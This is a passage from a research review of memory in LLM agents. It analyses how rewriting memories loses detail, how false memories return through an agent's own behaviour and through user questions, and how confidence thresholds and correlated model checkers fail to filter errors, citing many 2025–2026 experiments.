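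Perhaps the fault lies in a rigid routine that forces the model to consolidate on schedule. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control of their memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. Each could inspect, revise and delete its notes as it liked while working through the puzzle stream, with the maximum budget for reasoning. These are their scores on 50 test puzzles:

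| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models declined from their best scores. The paper describes every model as ending at or below its no-memory level, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own.

Some decline from the peak is almost inevitable, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle better than its score without memory. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem, and the results are more mixed. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost five puzzles, GLM 5.2 stayed the same, and Sonnet 5 gained four. With 50 puzzles and apparently one run per model, this is good evidence that a capable model's own notes can lower its score, but weak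 evidence that they usually will.

In a test of seven published memory systems, including Mem0, Letta and LangMem, each system's score fell from its peak in at least one setting, but the size of the fall varied greatly with the model. ACE, which maintains a growing "playbook" of short lessons, lost 50 points on one benchmark with GPT-5.4 mini and 10 with Sonnet 5.

Zhang and colleagues also ruled out prompt length as the explanation. When they padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with unrelated puzzles, accuracy fell by less than four points. They then tried to compensate for a damaged memory by automatically searching for a better prompt. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the best prompt worked by instructing the solver to treat its lessons as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

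In separate experiments, models could choose at each step to keep a solved puzzle, delete something, or write a lesson. They mostly kept puzzles and wrote few lessons. The kept puzzles accounted for nearly all the benefit, and the lessons alone were no better than having no memory.

According to the paper's abstract, agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. In the ten-run repeats with GPT-5.4, however, the choice helped when puzzles arrived one at a time (49.0% against 43.2%) but hurt when they arrived in batches of eight (39.8% against 47.8%).

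As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an independent rerun of these experiments. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) repeats the finding that rewriting first improves a memory and then makes it less useful, but adds no new test.

### The case for keeping the episodes

If rewriting loses information, an agent could keep its episodes and write no lessons. On the household chores, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 91% of the time with the full set of past episodes in its prompt, averaged over four repeats. With lessons from the same episodes, it succeeded 75% of the time using ACE, 69% using Agent Workflow Memory and 57% using Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a single document and rewrites it after every episode. Without memory, it succeeded 52% of the time.

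A model had summarised each of these episodes to save space, so they weren't entirely raw. Unlike the lessons, each summary covered only one episode, and no later update changed it. The result is therefore better evidence against merging and rewriting than against summarising.

Lessons did better than past episodes in a few cases. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email and payments, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with ACE and at most 70% with any selection of past episodes. Qwen3.5-27B completed 76% with a version of ACE that had access to correct answers, and 73% with the episodes. The test had 100 tasks, so these leads were four and three tasks.

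ACE is designed to address two forms of this loss: "brevity bias", a preference for short summaries that drop useful detail, and "context collapse", in which repeated rewriting shrinks a detailed text into a vague one. It therefore adds and edits separate short items instead of rewriting the whole playbook. An independent test at IBM confirms that this helps, but the 50-point fall with GPT-5.4 mini shows that it isn't enough for every model.

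That test comes from Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026). In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, they found that ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on AppWorld from 72.0% to 80.4%. Their own system gave a similar gain, and their experience with it supports both sides of the argument. Raw notes pile up as near-duplicates. If five tasks each teach the agent the same lesson about reading long lists page by page, a search returns five copies of it, which crowd out everything else. The researchers conclude that some merging is necessary just to keep the memory searchable.

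The amount of merging made a large difference. Jayaram and colleagues first asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules, and it condensed 290 lessons into 12 rules that "read well". Those 12 rules raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 2.9 points. They then allowed the model to merge two lessons only if following one was equivalent to following the other. This left 191 rules and raised the score by 9.5 points. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson each, the kind of rule a summariser tends to discard as unimportant.

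A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 55.4% when the system selected about 29 of its 199 rules for each task, compared with 51.2% with all the rules and 39.9% without memory. A system can therefore keep detail in the store without putting all of it in the prompt.

*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about whole episodes. An agent that received an account of a past episode, tailored to its current task, succeeded 62.3% of the time and used 48.9% fewer tokens than an agent that received the full record of the same episode. A full record contains a useful procedure but also old values, such as a file name or an account number, that no longer apply. The full records became less useful as they grew longer.

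The strongest objection to keeping everything is that an agent that runs for years will produce far more text than any prompt can hold, and Zhang and colleagues accept that storing episodes can't be the long-term answer. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, tested an agent under a strict limit on memory size. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long, and revised its memory every night. The limit rose from 19,500 to 117,000 tokens, so by the end the memory could hold less than a tenth of what the agent had read.

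After the tenth night, the agent correctly answered 76% of the questions about its conversations. An agent that kept only the most recent messages within the limit answered 14%. Recall showed no downward trend as facts aged, even for those that had been through ten nights of revision.

This is the best evidence that repeated consolidation can work, though its scope is limited. The test involved ten revisions, far fewer than the hundreds in the puzzle and household experiments, and used Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than GPT-5-nano. Opus 5.5 mostly had to retain facts about users, whereas the other experiments required models to generalise from episodes. The baseline was also easy to beat, because keeping only the latest messages discards nearly everything from earlier days. Searching the complete logs would have been a stronger baseline.

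Zou also altered some messages before each night's revision. When 40% of them contained random text from *Moby-Dick*, the agent recognised it as out of place and recall didn't change. When 40% contained plausible but wrong details, recall fell to 60%. On questions where at least one correct copy of the answer remained, the agent was right only 40% of the time, compared with 75% without alterations. Even a strong model can therefore write a plausible error into its memory when its input also contains the correct version.

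### Systems that do both

Several designs keep the episodes and also write lessons. Lam and colleagues pair an editable memory with a permanent log, so the system can return to the original words when a summary has drifted. *Use and Disuse* (2026) instructs the model to retell past events in less detail at each consolidation, but to carry established knowledge forward without shortening it. The model can still merge identical items and revise a fact when a later statement changes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) discards every inferred rule after a single use and keeps only the episodes and their outcomes.

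Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested a memory system in which the model writes up to three lessons from each episode and never edits them. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5% without memory and 87.0% with these lessons. When it could also follow a link from each lesson back to the original episode, it averaged 90.2%.

A plain collection of unedited lessons, including any duplicates and contradictions, did better than the lists and workflows that a model had tried to tidy. Three established methods that used the same past episodes had average scores between 80.3% and 81.7%. ExpeL, which reviews and edits its whole list of rules after every successful episode, scored lowest. The unedited lessons also differed in other ways, since they came from failures as well as successes and the agent saw all of them at once.

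## How a wrong memory returns through the agent's own behaviour

Keeping the original episodes protects a memory from careless rewriting only if the episodes are good evidence. Often they aren't, because the agent was already using its memory when it produced them. Suppose the store contains "User is vegetarian", the false entry that came from ordering Tom's lasagne. For two months the agent orders only vegetarian lunches, and the user, who likes most food, eats them. Then someone deletes the entry. That night the system reviews the order history, finds forty vegetarian lunches in a row, and writes "User is vegetarian" again.

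Nothing in the order history is false. The agent did order those lunches, so even a perfect log would lead to the wrong conclusion.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* distinguishes two ways for an error to continue. In propagation, the agent retrieves the old entry and acts on it again. In error reproduction, a model learns the error from behaviour that the old entry shaped and writes it into a new entry. Deleting the old entry prevents propagation, but the forty lunches it shaped are still in the history, and a model can learn the error from them again.

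### Agents imitate what they retrieve

This longer loop depends on agents acting as their memories suggest. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with agents that store past tasks with their own answers. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, another plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and a third identifies attacks on a network of smart devices. For each new task, the agent retrieves one to four similar past tasks and uses them as examples. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

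The researchers measured how similar each task was to the retrieved tasks and how similar the agent's answer was to the retrieved answers. The two similarities rose together, a pattern the researchers call the experience-following property. The correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar answers. Even an agent that ignored its memory would show some of the same pattern.

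A comparison using the driving agent gives stronger evidence. The researchers ran a second version that retrieved the same past situations but replaced the agent's stored answers with the paths from the original driving data. The version that retrieved its own answers did worse from the start. When it stored every answer, or every answer that a language model approved, the gap kept widening.

This is close to the test NELL's 67-day run lacked. Both versions had the same tasks and the same retrieved situations, so harder tasks can't explain the widening gap. Errors in the stored answers led to worse answers, which the agent then stored.

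### What the agent lets into its memory

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version of the paper under the same title. Its results appear in *最先端NLP勉強会2026* (Ida, 2026), a set of slides for a Japanese reading group. They include a fourth agent, which predicts numbers from a hidden linear formula, so the researchers could measure the exact error of each stored answer. All four agents started with a small memory and followed different rules for adding to it. The table shows the percentage of tasks they completed successfully:

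| Answers added to memory | Linear formula | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 16.8 | 40.1 | 71.5 |
| All | 55.5 | 13.1 | 32.3 | 59.9 |
| Those GPT-4o-mini approves | 63.2 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 74.0 |
| Those GPT-4.1-mini approves | 65.8 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 68.8 |
| Those a specially trained GPT-4.1-mini approves | 67.4 | 34.7 | 47.4 | 79.5 |
| Those that match the correct answer | 71.0 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 85.4 |

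For the linear formula, the researchers used four increasingly strict limits on the size of the error instead of the judges.

All four agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Better judges generally helped, and 300 labelled examples were enough to train the best language-model judge. Ida questions whether labelling 300 examples per task is really cheap, especially where a correct answer is hard to define. The network results also depend heavily on the set-up. In the 2025 version, the strictest rule raised success on that task from 60% to only 63%.

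A memory can still help when much of it is wrong. In the 2025 version, the hospital agent added 1,781 answers that GPT-4o-mini had approved. It answered only about 750 questions correctly in the whole run, so at least 1,000 of the added answers must have been wrong. Its success rate was 31%, compared with 17% for a fixed memory of 100 entries. Perhaps code that gives the wrong answer can still show the agent which tables to look in. But when the agent stored everything, about 87% of its additions were wrong, and its success rate fell to 13%.

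Ida also noticed that the agents imitated their memories more closely when a language-model judge chose what to store. One question in the slides is whether answers in a style the judge favours might enter memory, lead the agent to write more in that style, and gain approval again. Xiong and colleagues didn't test this.

### Later results as quality labels

Because agents imitate their memories, the result of a new task is also evidence about the entries the agent retrieved for it. If an agent has used an entry for ten tasks and failed eight of them, the entry is probably a bad example. Xiong and colleagues call these later results "free quality labels".

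The researchers used the labels in a deletion rule. Once the agent has retrieved an entry more than a set number of times, the system averages the results of the tasks it was retrieved for and deletes the entry if the average is too low. When the researchers scored the results against correct answers, Ida shows that success rose from 38.7% to 42.1% on hospital records, from 51.0% to 51.8% in driving and from 85.4% to 89.6% on network attacks, but fell from 71.0% to 69.8% on the linear formula.

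Some of the deleted entries contained answers that had passed the check. The agent retrieved them because the old task resembled the new one, but the new task needed a different answer. Xiong and colleagues call this "misaligned experience replay". NELL had a similar problem with "white", a real fly gene that was a poor example to learn from. A check made when an entry is added can't easily catch this problem, because it examines the old answer, not its effect on later tasks.

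The labels require no extra work only if something reliable is already scoring the tasks. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o-mini judged both the original answers and the later tasks. The deletion rule lowered success from 37% to 34% in driving and from 61% to 53% on network attacks, because the judge's mistakes made the system delete good entries and keep bad ones.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* describes a self-grading agent's stored grades as a kind of reward, because they affect which memories the agent later trusts and imitates. A correct result can also mislead the agent if it was reached by accident. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) reviews several studies in which errors, random variation or accidental successes enter an agent's memory as experience.

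### Through the memory and through the conversation

In a conversation, an error can also return through the user. Suppose an assistant tells a user, "Your flight is on Tuesday," when it is on Thursday. The memory system may store the wrong day. The user may also believe the assistant and ask, "What should I pack on Monday night?" That question assumes the wrong day, so the next answer may repeat the mistake even if the memory doesn't contain it.

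Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated these routes. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns, with a language model playing the user. At the third turn, they prepared a correct reply and a false one that differed in a single fact. They gave either reply to the memory system and either to the simulated user, which produced four versions of each conversation. Each version then continued on its own for another 12 turns.

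The memory-update effect is the difference between the version in which only the memory system received the false reply and the version with no error. The question-feedback effect is the same difference when only the simulated user received it. The interaction effect is the effect of giving the false reply to both, minus the sum of those two effects. For example, if the false reply raised the chance of a false answer by 50 points when only the memory system received it, by 20 when only the simulated user did, and by 60 when both did, the interaction effect would be −10.

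The interactions were mostly negative or close to zero, probably because the two effects overlap. A reply that is already wrong because of the memory can't become wrong again because of the question. The memory route generally had a stronger and longer-lasting effect than question feedback, which depended more on whether later questions returned to the subject.

With errors in both places, false statements in the assistant's ordinary replies soon became rare. On the next turn, they were 58 percentage points more common than in the clean version for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 points more common for OLMo3-7B. Twelve turns later, the differences were 4 and 7 points. But the error could still be in memory after it stopped appearing in replies. Direct questions about the fact often made it reappear, with differences of 94 and 77 points on the next turn.

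These figures show how errors behave once they are in memory, not how often they get there, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the false reply had put its error into the memory (125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo). Both models are also very small by current standards. A language model decided which replies contained the error, and when GLM-5.2 rechecked all 35,280 decisions, it agreed with 92%. GLM-5.2 found fewer errors, but the overall effects were in the same direction.

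How long an error lasted also depended on how the system stored it. The error gradually disappeared from a memory that a model rewrote after every turn, but it stayed in one that kept each turn as a separate entry. Repeated rewriting can destroy a true detail such as "mild", but here it also removed false ones, whereas keeping every entry preserves both.

An error can disappear from an agent's memory without being corrected. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly records that it is in a bathroom and that a metal pot contains an unknown substance. The agent is actually in a kitchen, and the pot is empty. After observing both facts, the agent corrected the location but kept the error about the pot. In later updates, the location became wrong again, although the agent hadn't moved, and the claim about the pot disappeared without being corrected. This is a single example, but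 it shows that a correction may not last.

Xiao and colleagues also tried repairing the damage two turns after the error. They restored the memory, the conversation or both to the state from the clean version, then asked direct questions about the fact over the remaining turns. The remaining effect is the average increase in false answers over the clean version:

| What the researchers restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
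|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | – |
| Conversation | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Restoring both the memory and the conversation leaves hardly anything that differs from the clean version, so the 98.3% is almost guaranteed. The middle rows are more informative, because they show that restoring the memory alone helped far more than restoring the conversation alone, but still left nearly a third of the effect. Someone who deletes a false memory mid-chat should probably start a new chat as well. A real system has no clean version to copy from, so it would have to find the error before it could repair it.

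### When agents keep the lessons they infer

Xiong and colleagues studied stored answers, and Xiao and colleagues studied stored facts. *More Memory, Worse Agents* examines lessons that a model infers from episodes. It compares agents that keep these lessons with agents that use each one once and discard it, a design it calls Anti-Persistence.

Before each task, an Anti-Persistence agent retrieves similar episodes. It can use them directly, or have a model turn them into guidance for the current task. The model can extract useful actions or an overall plan from successful episodes, and write rules about what to avoid based on failed ones. The agent chooses among these options based on which worked on similar tasks.

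The experiments covered household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and school science tasks in ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. The table gives average success after the tenth round, as a percentage. Each model's figure is an average over the three sets of tasks:

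| What the agent keeps | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| Episodes | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Lessons | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Episodes and lessons | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
| Episodes, with temporary guidance | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

The paper's title overstates the problem. For every model and set of tasks, agents that kept only lessons did better than agents with no memory. But adding stored lessons to stored episodes lowered the overall average by about four points. Llama lost ten points and Qwen nearly five, while Gemma, the most successful model, gained two. Gemma did almost as well with both kinds of memory as with temporary guidance, so stronger models may gain much less from discarding their lessons.

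Temporary guidance did better than episodes alone for all three models, so the lessons themselves were often useful. Anti-Persistence also chose when and how to write them, however, which may account for some of its advantage. A closer comparison kept the method for producing guidance and changed only whether the agent stored it for later tasks:

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
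|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

On ALFWorld, storing its guidance left Llama slightly below the 29.3% it scored with no memory. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the 28-point difference is far larger than the variation between runs. The three-point difference for Qwen on the same tasks is much less convincing.

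This comparison is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm, but it doesn't show how. The agent may have kept retrieving the same bad rule (propagation) or learned it again from its own episodes (reproduction). Or rules that were correct for one task may have misled the agent on another.

A smaller test suggests that bad advice isn't always very harmful. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for 30 AppWorld tasks, one correct and one wrong. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills (about five more tasks) and 20% with the wrong ones (about one fewer). The skills stayed fixed, so the test couldn't show whether an error would grow over time.

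### Three chances to stop an error

For an error to return in a new lesson, three things have to happen. *More Memory, Worse Agents* gives each a probability:

- *q* is the chance that a model writing a lesson reads at least one episode in which the agent had a bad lesson in its prompt.
- *α* is the chance that the new lesson is bad, given that the model has read such an episode.
- *η* is the chance that the system accepts the new lesson into memory, given that it is bad and the model has read such an episode.

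The chance of all three is *q* × *α* × *η*. If the values are 40%, 50% and 60%, the product is 0.12, so about 12 of every 100 attempts to write a lesson would store a bad lesson with an earlier bad lesson in its history. Halving any one value would halve that number. Retrieving fewer affected episodes lowers *q*, interpreting them more carefully lowers *α*, and a stricter check on admission lowers *η*. Anti-Persistence never stores a lesson, so its *η* is zero, but bad temporary guidance can still affect the episode it stores.

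Some of the 12 may not come from error reproduction, because a model can also write bad lessons from good episodes. If it does so 20% of the time, about 5 of the 12 (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6) would appear even if the earlier lessons had no influence. Only the other 7 would be due to the bad history, assuming the two groups of episodes were otherwise alike. A high *α* is therefore weak evidence of error reproduction unless researchers compare it with the rate for lessons without that history.

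These probabilities also describe only one attempt to write a lesson. They don't show whether bad lessons become more common over many rounds, so *α* can't replace *r* in the recursion for compounding error.

### Do bad lessons have bad descendants?

The paper makes that comparison using its own records. Whenever an agent completed a task, the researchers noted which stored lessons had been in its prompt. If a model later wrote a new lesson from that episode, they counted those stored lessons as the new lesson's parents.

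To identify bad lessons, they compared test tasks in which the agent had retrieved a lesson with those in which it hadn't, and flagged the lesson if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower with it. In most of the six combinations of model and tasks, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

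Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but so could task difficulty. Suppose cooling an object is harder than moving one. An agent retrieves a lesson about cooling mainly on cooling tasks, which it fails more often, so the lesson gets flagged. A new lesson drawn from the same episodes will also be about cooling and will get flagged for the same reason. Both the parent and its descendant would count as bad even if neither contained an error.

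The flags are also unreliable because a lesson needed only three retrievals to qualify. One failure in three attempts gives a success rate of 67%, which would be enough to flag the lesson if the agent succeeded on 75% of the other tasks.

The paper acknowledges these limits and calls its audit descriptive. It doesn't control for difficulty or report the number of lessons in each group, so a gap of 55 points could come from hundreds of lessons or a handful. The researchers also hadn't checked the totals against the detailed logs.

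The experiments give much better evidence for propagation than for reproduction. Xiong and colleagues replaced stored answers with correct ones and saw the agent's results improve. No comparable test in *More Memory, Worse Agents* shows a faulty lesson causing a new one. To test for reproduction, researchers could repeat the same tasks with and without the faulty lesson in the prompt, then have a model write new lessons from each set of episodes without seeing the original lesson. If the error appeared more often in lessons from the episodes that included the faulty lesson, it must have returned through the agent's behaviour.

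### When the user is part of the loop

In the vegetarian lunch example, the user accepted each lunch, and the system later treated these acceptances as evidence of a preference, even though the user was responding to what the agent had offered.

Suppose someone who eats meat chooses a vegetarian lunch 30% of the time when the menu has both. The chance of them choosing five in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, whereas a vegetarian would choose one every time. Five vegetarian lunches in a row would therefore be strong evidence that the user is vegetarian. But if the agent offers only vegetarian lunches, a meat eater will probably eat all five too, so the lunches provide almost no evidence. A system that records what the user ate but not what else was on offer can't distinguish these cases.

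After two months of vegetarian lunches, the user may also come to prefer them, or even give up meat. The stored belief would then be true partly because the agent had acted on it, and a test that compared the memory with the user's current diet would count it as correct.

A user can break the loop by objecting. Asking "Why is it always vegetarian?" would be enough to expose the mistake, but a user who doesn't know about the entry may not think to ask. Omissions can be even harder to object to. If an agent wrongly believes that a user dislikes technical detail and leaves it out, the user may never find out what is missing.

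Of these experiments, the question-feedback test by Xiao and colleagues is the closest to this situation, because the simulated user's questions depended on what the assistant had said. Question feedback had a weaker effect than memory, but the study lasted only 12 turns after the error, and a language model played the user. A person who knows when their flight leaves might correct the assistant immediately, while someone who uses an assistant for months has far more opportunities to adapt to its mistakes. The experiment therefore can't show whether the effect would be stronger or weaker with real users.

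## Confidence thresholds and agreement between sources

The earliest chance to stop an error is when the agent decides whether to store a memory. If it never stores the false memory "User is vegetarian", it can't order two months of lunches based on it. A system can score how likely each candidate memory is to be true and store only those that reach a confidence threshold. The threshold helps only if the scores separate true candidates from false ones, which is hard when the scores depend on what the system already treats as true.

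### NELL's promotion rule

Carlson and colleagues describe two ways NELL's integrator could promote a candidate. One extractor was enough if it gave the candidate a probability above 0.9. Otherwise, at least two extractors had to propose it, but their scores could be lower.

The phrase and list extractors both calculated probabilities as 1 − 0.5ᶜ. For the phrase extractor, *c* was the number of accepted phrases that matched the candidate. For the list extractor, it was the number of page templates, the repeated formatting around the items in a web list. Three phrases give 0.875 and four give 0.9375, so the phrase extractor on its own needed four to promote a candidate.

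The formula treats the phrases as independent, so if each has a 50% chance of being misleading, the chance that all four are misleading is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

Suppose NELL has wrongly stored "Internet cookies" as a baked good. From that entry it could learn the phrases "delete your X", "clear X from your browser", "X stored on your computer" and "your browser saves X". All four match "temporary files", which scores 0.9375 and is stored as a baked good too. But these phrases indicate baked goods only if Internet cookies are baked goods, so together they provide no more evidence than the single entry that produced them.

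The second route had a similar weakness. The spelling extractor judged only candidates that other extractors had proposed, and it supported those it gave a probability of at least 0.75. A single matching phrase and a familiar word ending could therefore be enough, even if both came from one entry, as with "persistent cookies".

### Independent and shared errors

Carlson and colleagues wanted extractors that made uncorrelated errors. Two independent checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ* and each has an error rate of *e*, the chance becomes

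*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, both checkers are wrong 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the time. When the first checker is wrong, the second is also wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. Requiring both to agree therefore removes 45% of the first checker's errors instead of 90%.

Language models from different companies can have even more strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The figure doesn't transfer directly to checkers that are either right or wrong, because a forecasting error is a distance from the outcome. But if two checkers were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors had that correlation, both would be wrong 7.9% of the time, and the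 second would catch only about a fifth of the first one's errors.

More votes don't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

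These studies tested answers and predictions. Checking whether a transcript supports a sentence is a different task, and errors may be less correlated across models when the models are given the evidence.

### Constraints that don't depend on the score

NELL also had rules about which beliefs could be true together. Some categories were mutually exclusive, so once NELL had stored "denial" as an emotion, it would not promote the word as a city, however many phrases suggested it was one. NELL also checked the types of the names in a relation. Before it could store that an athlete played for a team, the first name had to be at least a candidate athlete and the second at least a candidate team, and neither could already belong to a category that excluded the required type.

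The same rules helped train the list and spelling extractors, which could use a known emotion as an example of something that wasn't a city. Carlson and colleagues call this coupling, because the extractors for different categories and relations learn together and limit one another's mistakes.

People wrote these constraints into the system before it started learning, so they can catch errors that high scores miss. The rule that no emotion is a city doesn't depend on what the system has learned, whereas four phrases may all rest on one false belief. But the rule needs a correct entry in the other category to work. Casino spam probably fitted none of NELL's other categories, so mutual exclusion couldn't keep it out of card games. The 2010 version also never removed beliefs, so if it had promoted "denial" as a city first, the same rule would have kept the word out of emotions.

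Making categories compete for terms reduces drift but doesn't end it. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, tested a program that collected ten kinds of biomedical term from 16 million research abstracts. The program dropped any phrase that matched more than one category in the same round, but its precision still fell from 90.3% for the first 200 terms in each category to 62.0% for terms 801 to 1,000.

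They then added a filter that compares each new term with the oldest and newest terms in its category:

drift = similarity to the first *n* terms / similarity to the last *m* terms

Two terms are similar if they tend to appear in the same contexts. The program divided each candidate's similarity to early additions by its similarity to recent ones, and rejected candidates with a ratio below 0.2. A low ratio means that the candidate resembles recent additions much more than early ones, which suggests that the category has drifted.

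With *n* = 100 and *m* = 5, precision for terms 801 to 1,000 rose from 62.0% to 79.3%. For genetic mutations, it rose from 33% to 92%. The researchers chose the threshold by experiment, and the 79.3% figure is somewhat inflated because it was the best result from four settings, but precision was 72.1% even with the worst setting.

Applying the same filter only after the program had finished left precision at about 62%. By then the bad terms had helped the program find other bad terms, which moved up the list to replace the ones the filter removed. The text and starting examples were the same both times, so this is strong evidence that inherited errors caused much of the late decline.

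McIntosh and Curran also ran the program 50 times, starting each run with different terms from the program's earlier output, and favoured the terms that the most runs found. Precision for terms 801 to 1,000 ranged from 59.1% to 72.1%, depending on how they drew the starting terms. The runs all used the same text, so they could still produce the same mistakes.

An agent could use a similar filter by comparing each new entry with the user's earliest statements as well as its own recent notes. But people change, and if a vegetarian started eating fish, an accurate entry saying so would also look like drift. When an entry fails the filter, it would be better for the agent to ask the user about it than to reject it.

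### Facts with only one source

NELL could be strict because the same facts appear in many places on the web. Suppose a true fact appears in 20 sentences, and a strict check has a 30% chance of accepting it from any one of them. If the sentences are independent, the chance of accepting the fact at least once is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. A user may mention a peanut allergy only once, and the same check would then have a 30% chance of accepting it.

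Requiring several sources would exclude much of what an agent most needs to know about its user. The agent can't get additional sources by rereading its own notes, because a summary, a profile entry and a later reflection may all derive from one remark. It also can't count behaviour that the stored belief influenced, such as the user eating vegetarian lunches that the agent ordered because it believed the user was vegetarian.

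Often the same language model extracts a candidate fact, scores it and checks it. If the model misreads "my colleague Tom is coming" when extracting the fact, it may misread the sentence again when checking. The agent needs either information from outside that model, such as the user's answer to a question, or a score that reliably identifies the model's mistakes.

### How well language models score extracted facts

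A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its "80% confident" beliefs are true. Calibration alone isn't enough to set a useful threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a system that assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. That system is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

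Recent tests of extraction have also found badly calibrated models. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested two inexpensive models on extracting the names of hacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from 315 security reports. Their average stated confidence was between 80 and just over 90 out of 100, but only 5% to 32% of their answers matched the reference list. A more expensive model, GPT-6.1-Sol, was similarly overconfident.

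The strict reference list exaggerates this gap because it contains only the main names in each incident. Qian estimated that about 20% of the wrong answers were relevant names missing from the list, and only 1.2% had no support in the report. Most of the rest, about 66%, were names the report mentioned only as background. This is the same kind of mistake as recording Tom's diet as the user's, since the words are in the source but the model attaches them to the wrong thing.

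Confidence was a better guide when Qian measured it by counting how many of five repeated extractions found the same name. For one model's answers about hacker groups, precision was 50% in the most consistent 30% of answers, compared with 32% overall. But adding one sentence with a false attribution changed the models' high-confidence judgments in at least 95.6% of 45 test cases. Consistency can help people decide which answers to review first, but it doesn't show that an answer is true.

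Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested how well three confidence scores separated GPT-4o's correct readings of business invoice fields from its wrong ones. The model read 73% of the fields correctly. Each score was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct field gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.69 for the model's stated confidence, 0.71 for the probabilities of the words it produced, and 0.74 for agreement between five readings.

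Kumar then had the same model read each invoice with two prompts. One had it go through the fields in turn, and the other had it list whatever values stood out. With the first, the model tended to invent values for missing fields, and with the second, to overlook fields that were hard to see. Adding agreement between the two readings to a trained classifier that already used other signals raised AUC from 0.91 to 0.93 and cut a measure of errors among accepted fields by a third. The exact gain is uncertain with only 267 test fields, but the result suggests that a second reading is more useful when it is likely to make different errors from the first.

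The classifier also used confidence scores and text matches from a text-recognition program separate from the language model. These alone were enough to reach an AUC of 0.90. An agent storing a remark from a chat has no such outside evidence, unless it can check the remark against something like a calendar or an order.

Models can also help separate their own supported claims about users from unsupported ones. In the personalised writing tests by Sun and colleagues, these self-checks had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.83, depending on the model. The models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, but with only 12 models, the margin of error includes no relationship. A developer who replaces one model with another should therefore test the threshold again.

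### Screening by the same model or a stronger one

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) has the agent's own model rate how well the source supports each candidate memory, from 0 to 1. It averages five ratings per candidate and admits those that score at least 0.7. On short, simple texts with equal numbers of true and false claims, this cut the share of false claims in the store from 50% to 1.2%.

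Repeating the check improved precision very little. Going from one rating to ten raised the precision of Qwen2.5-32B from 93.1% to 94.4%, with a less strict threshold, and made almost no difference for the three other models. If the ratings had been independent, ten should have been much better than one.

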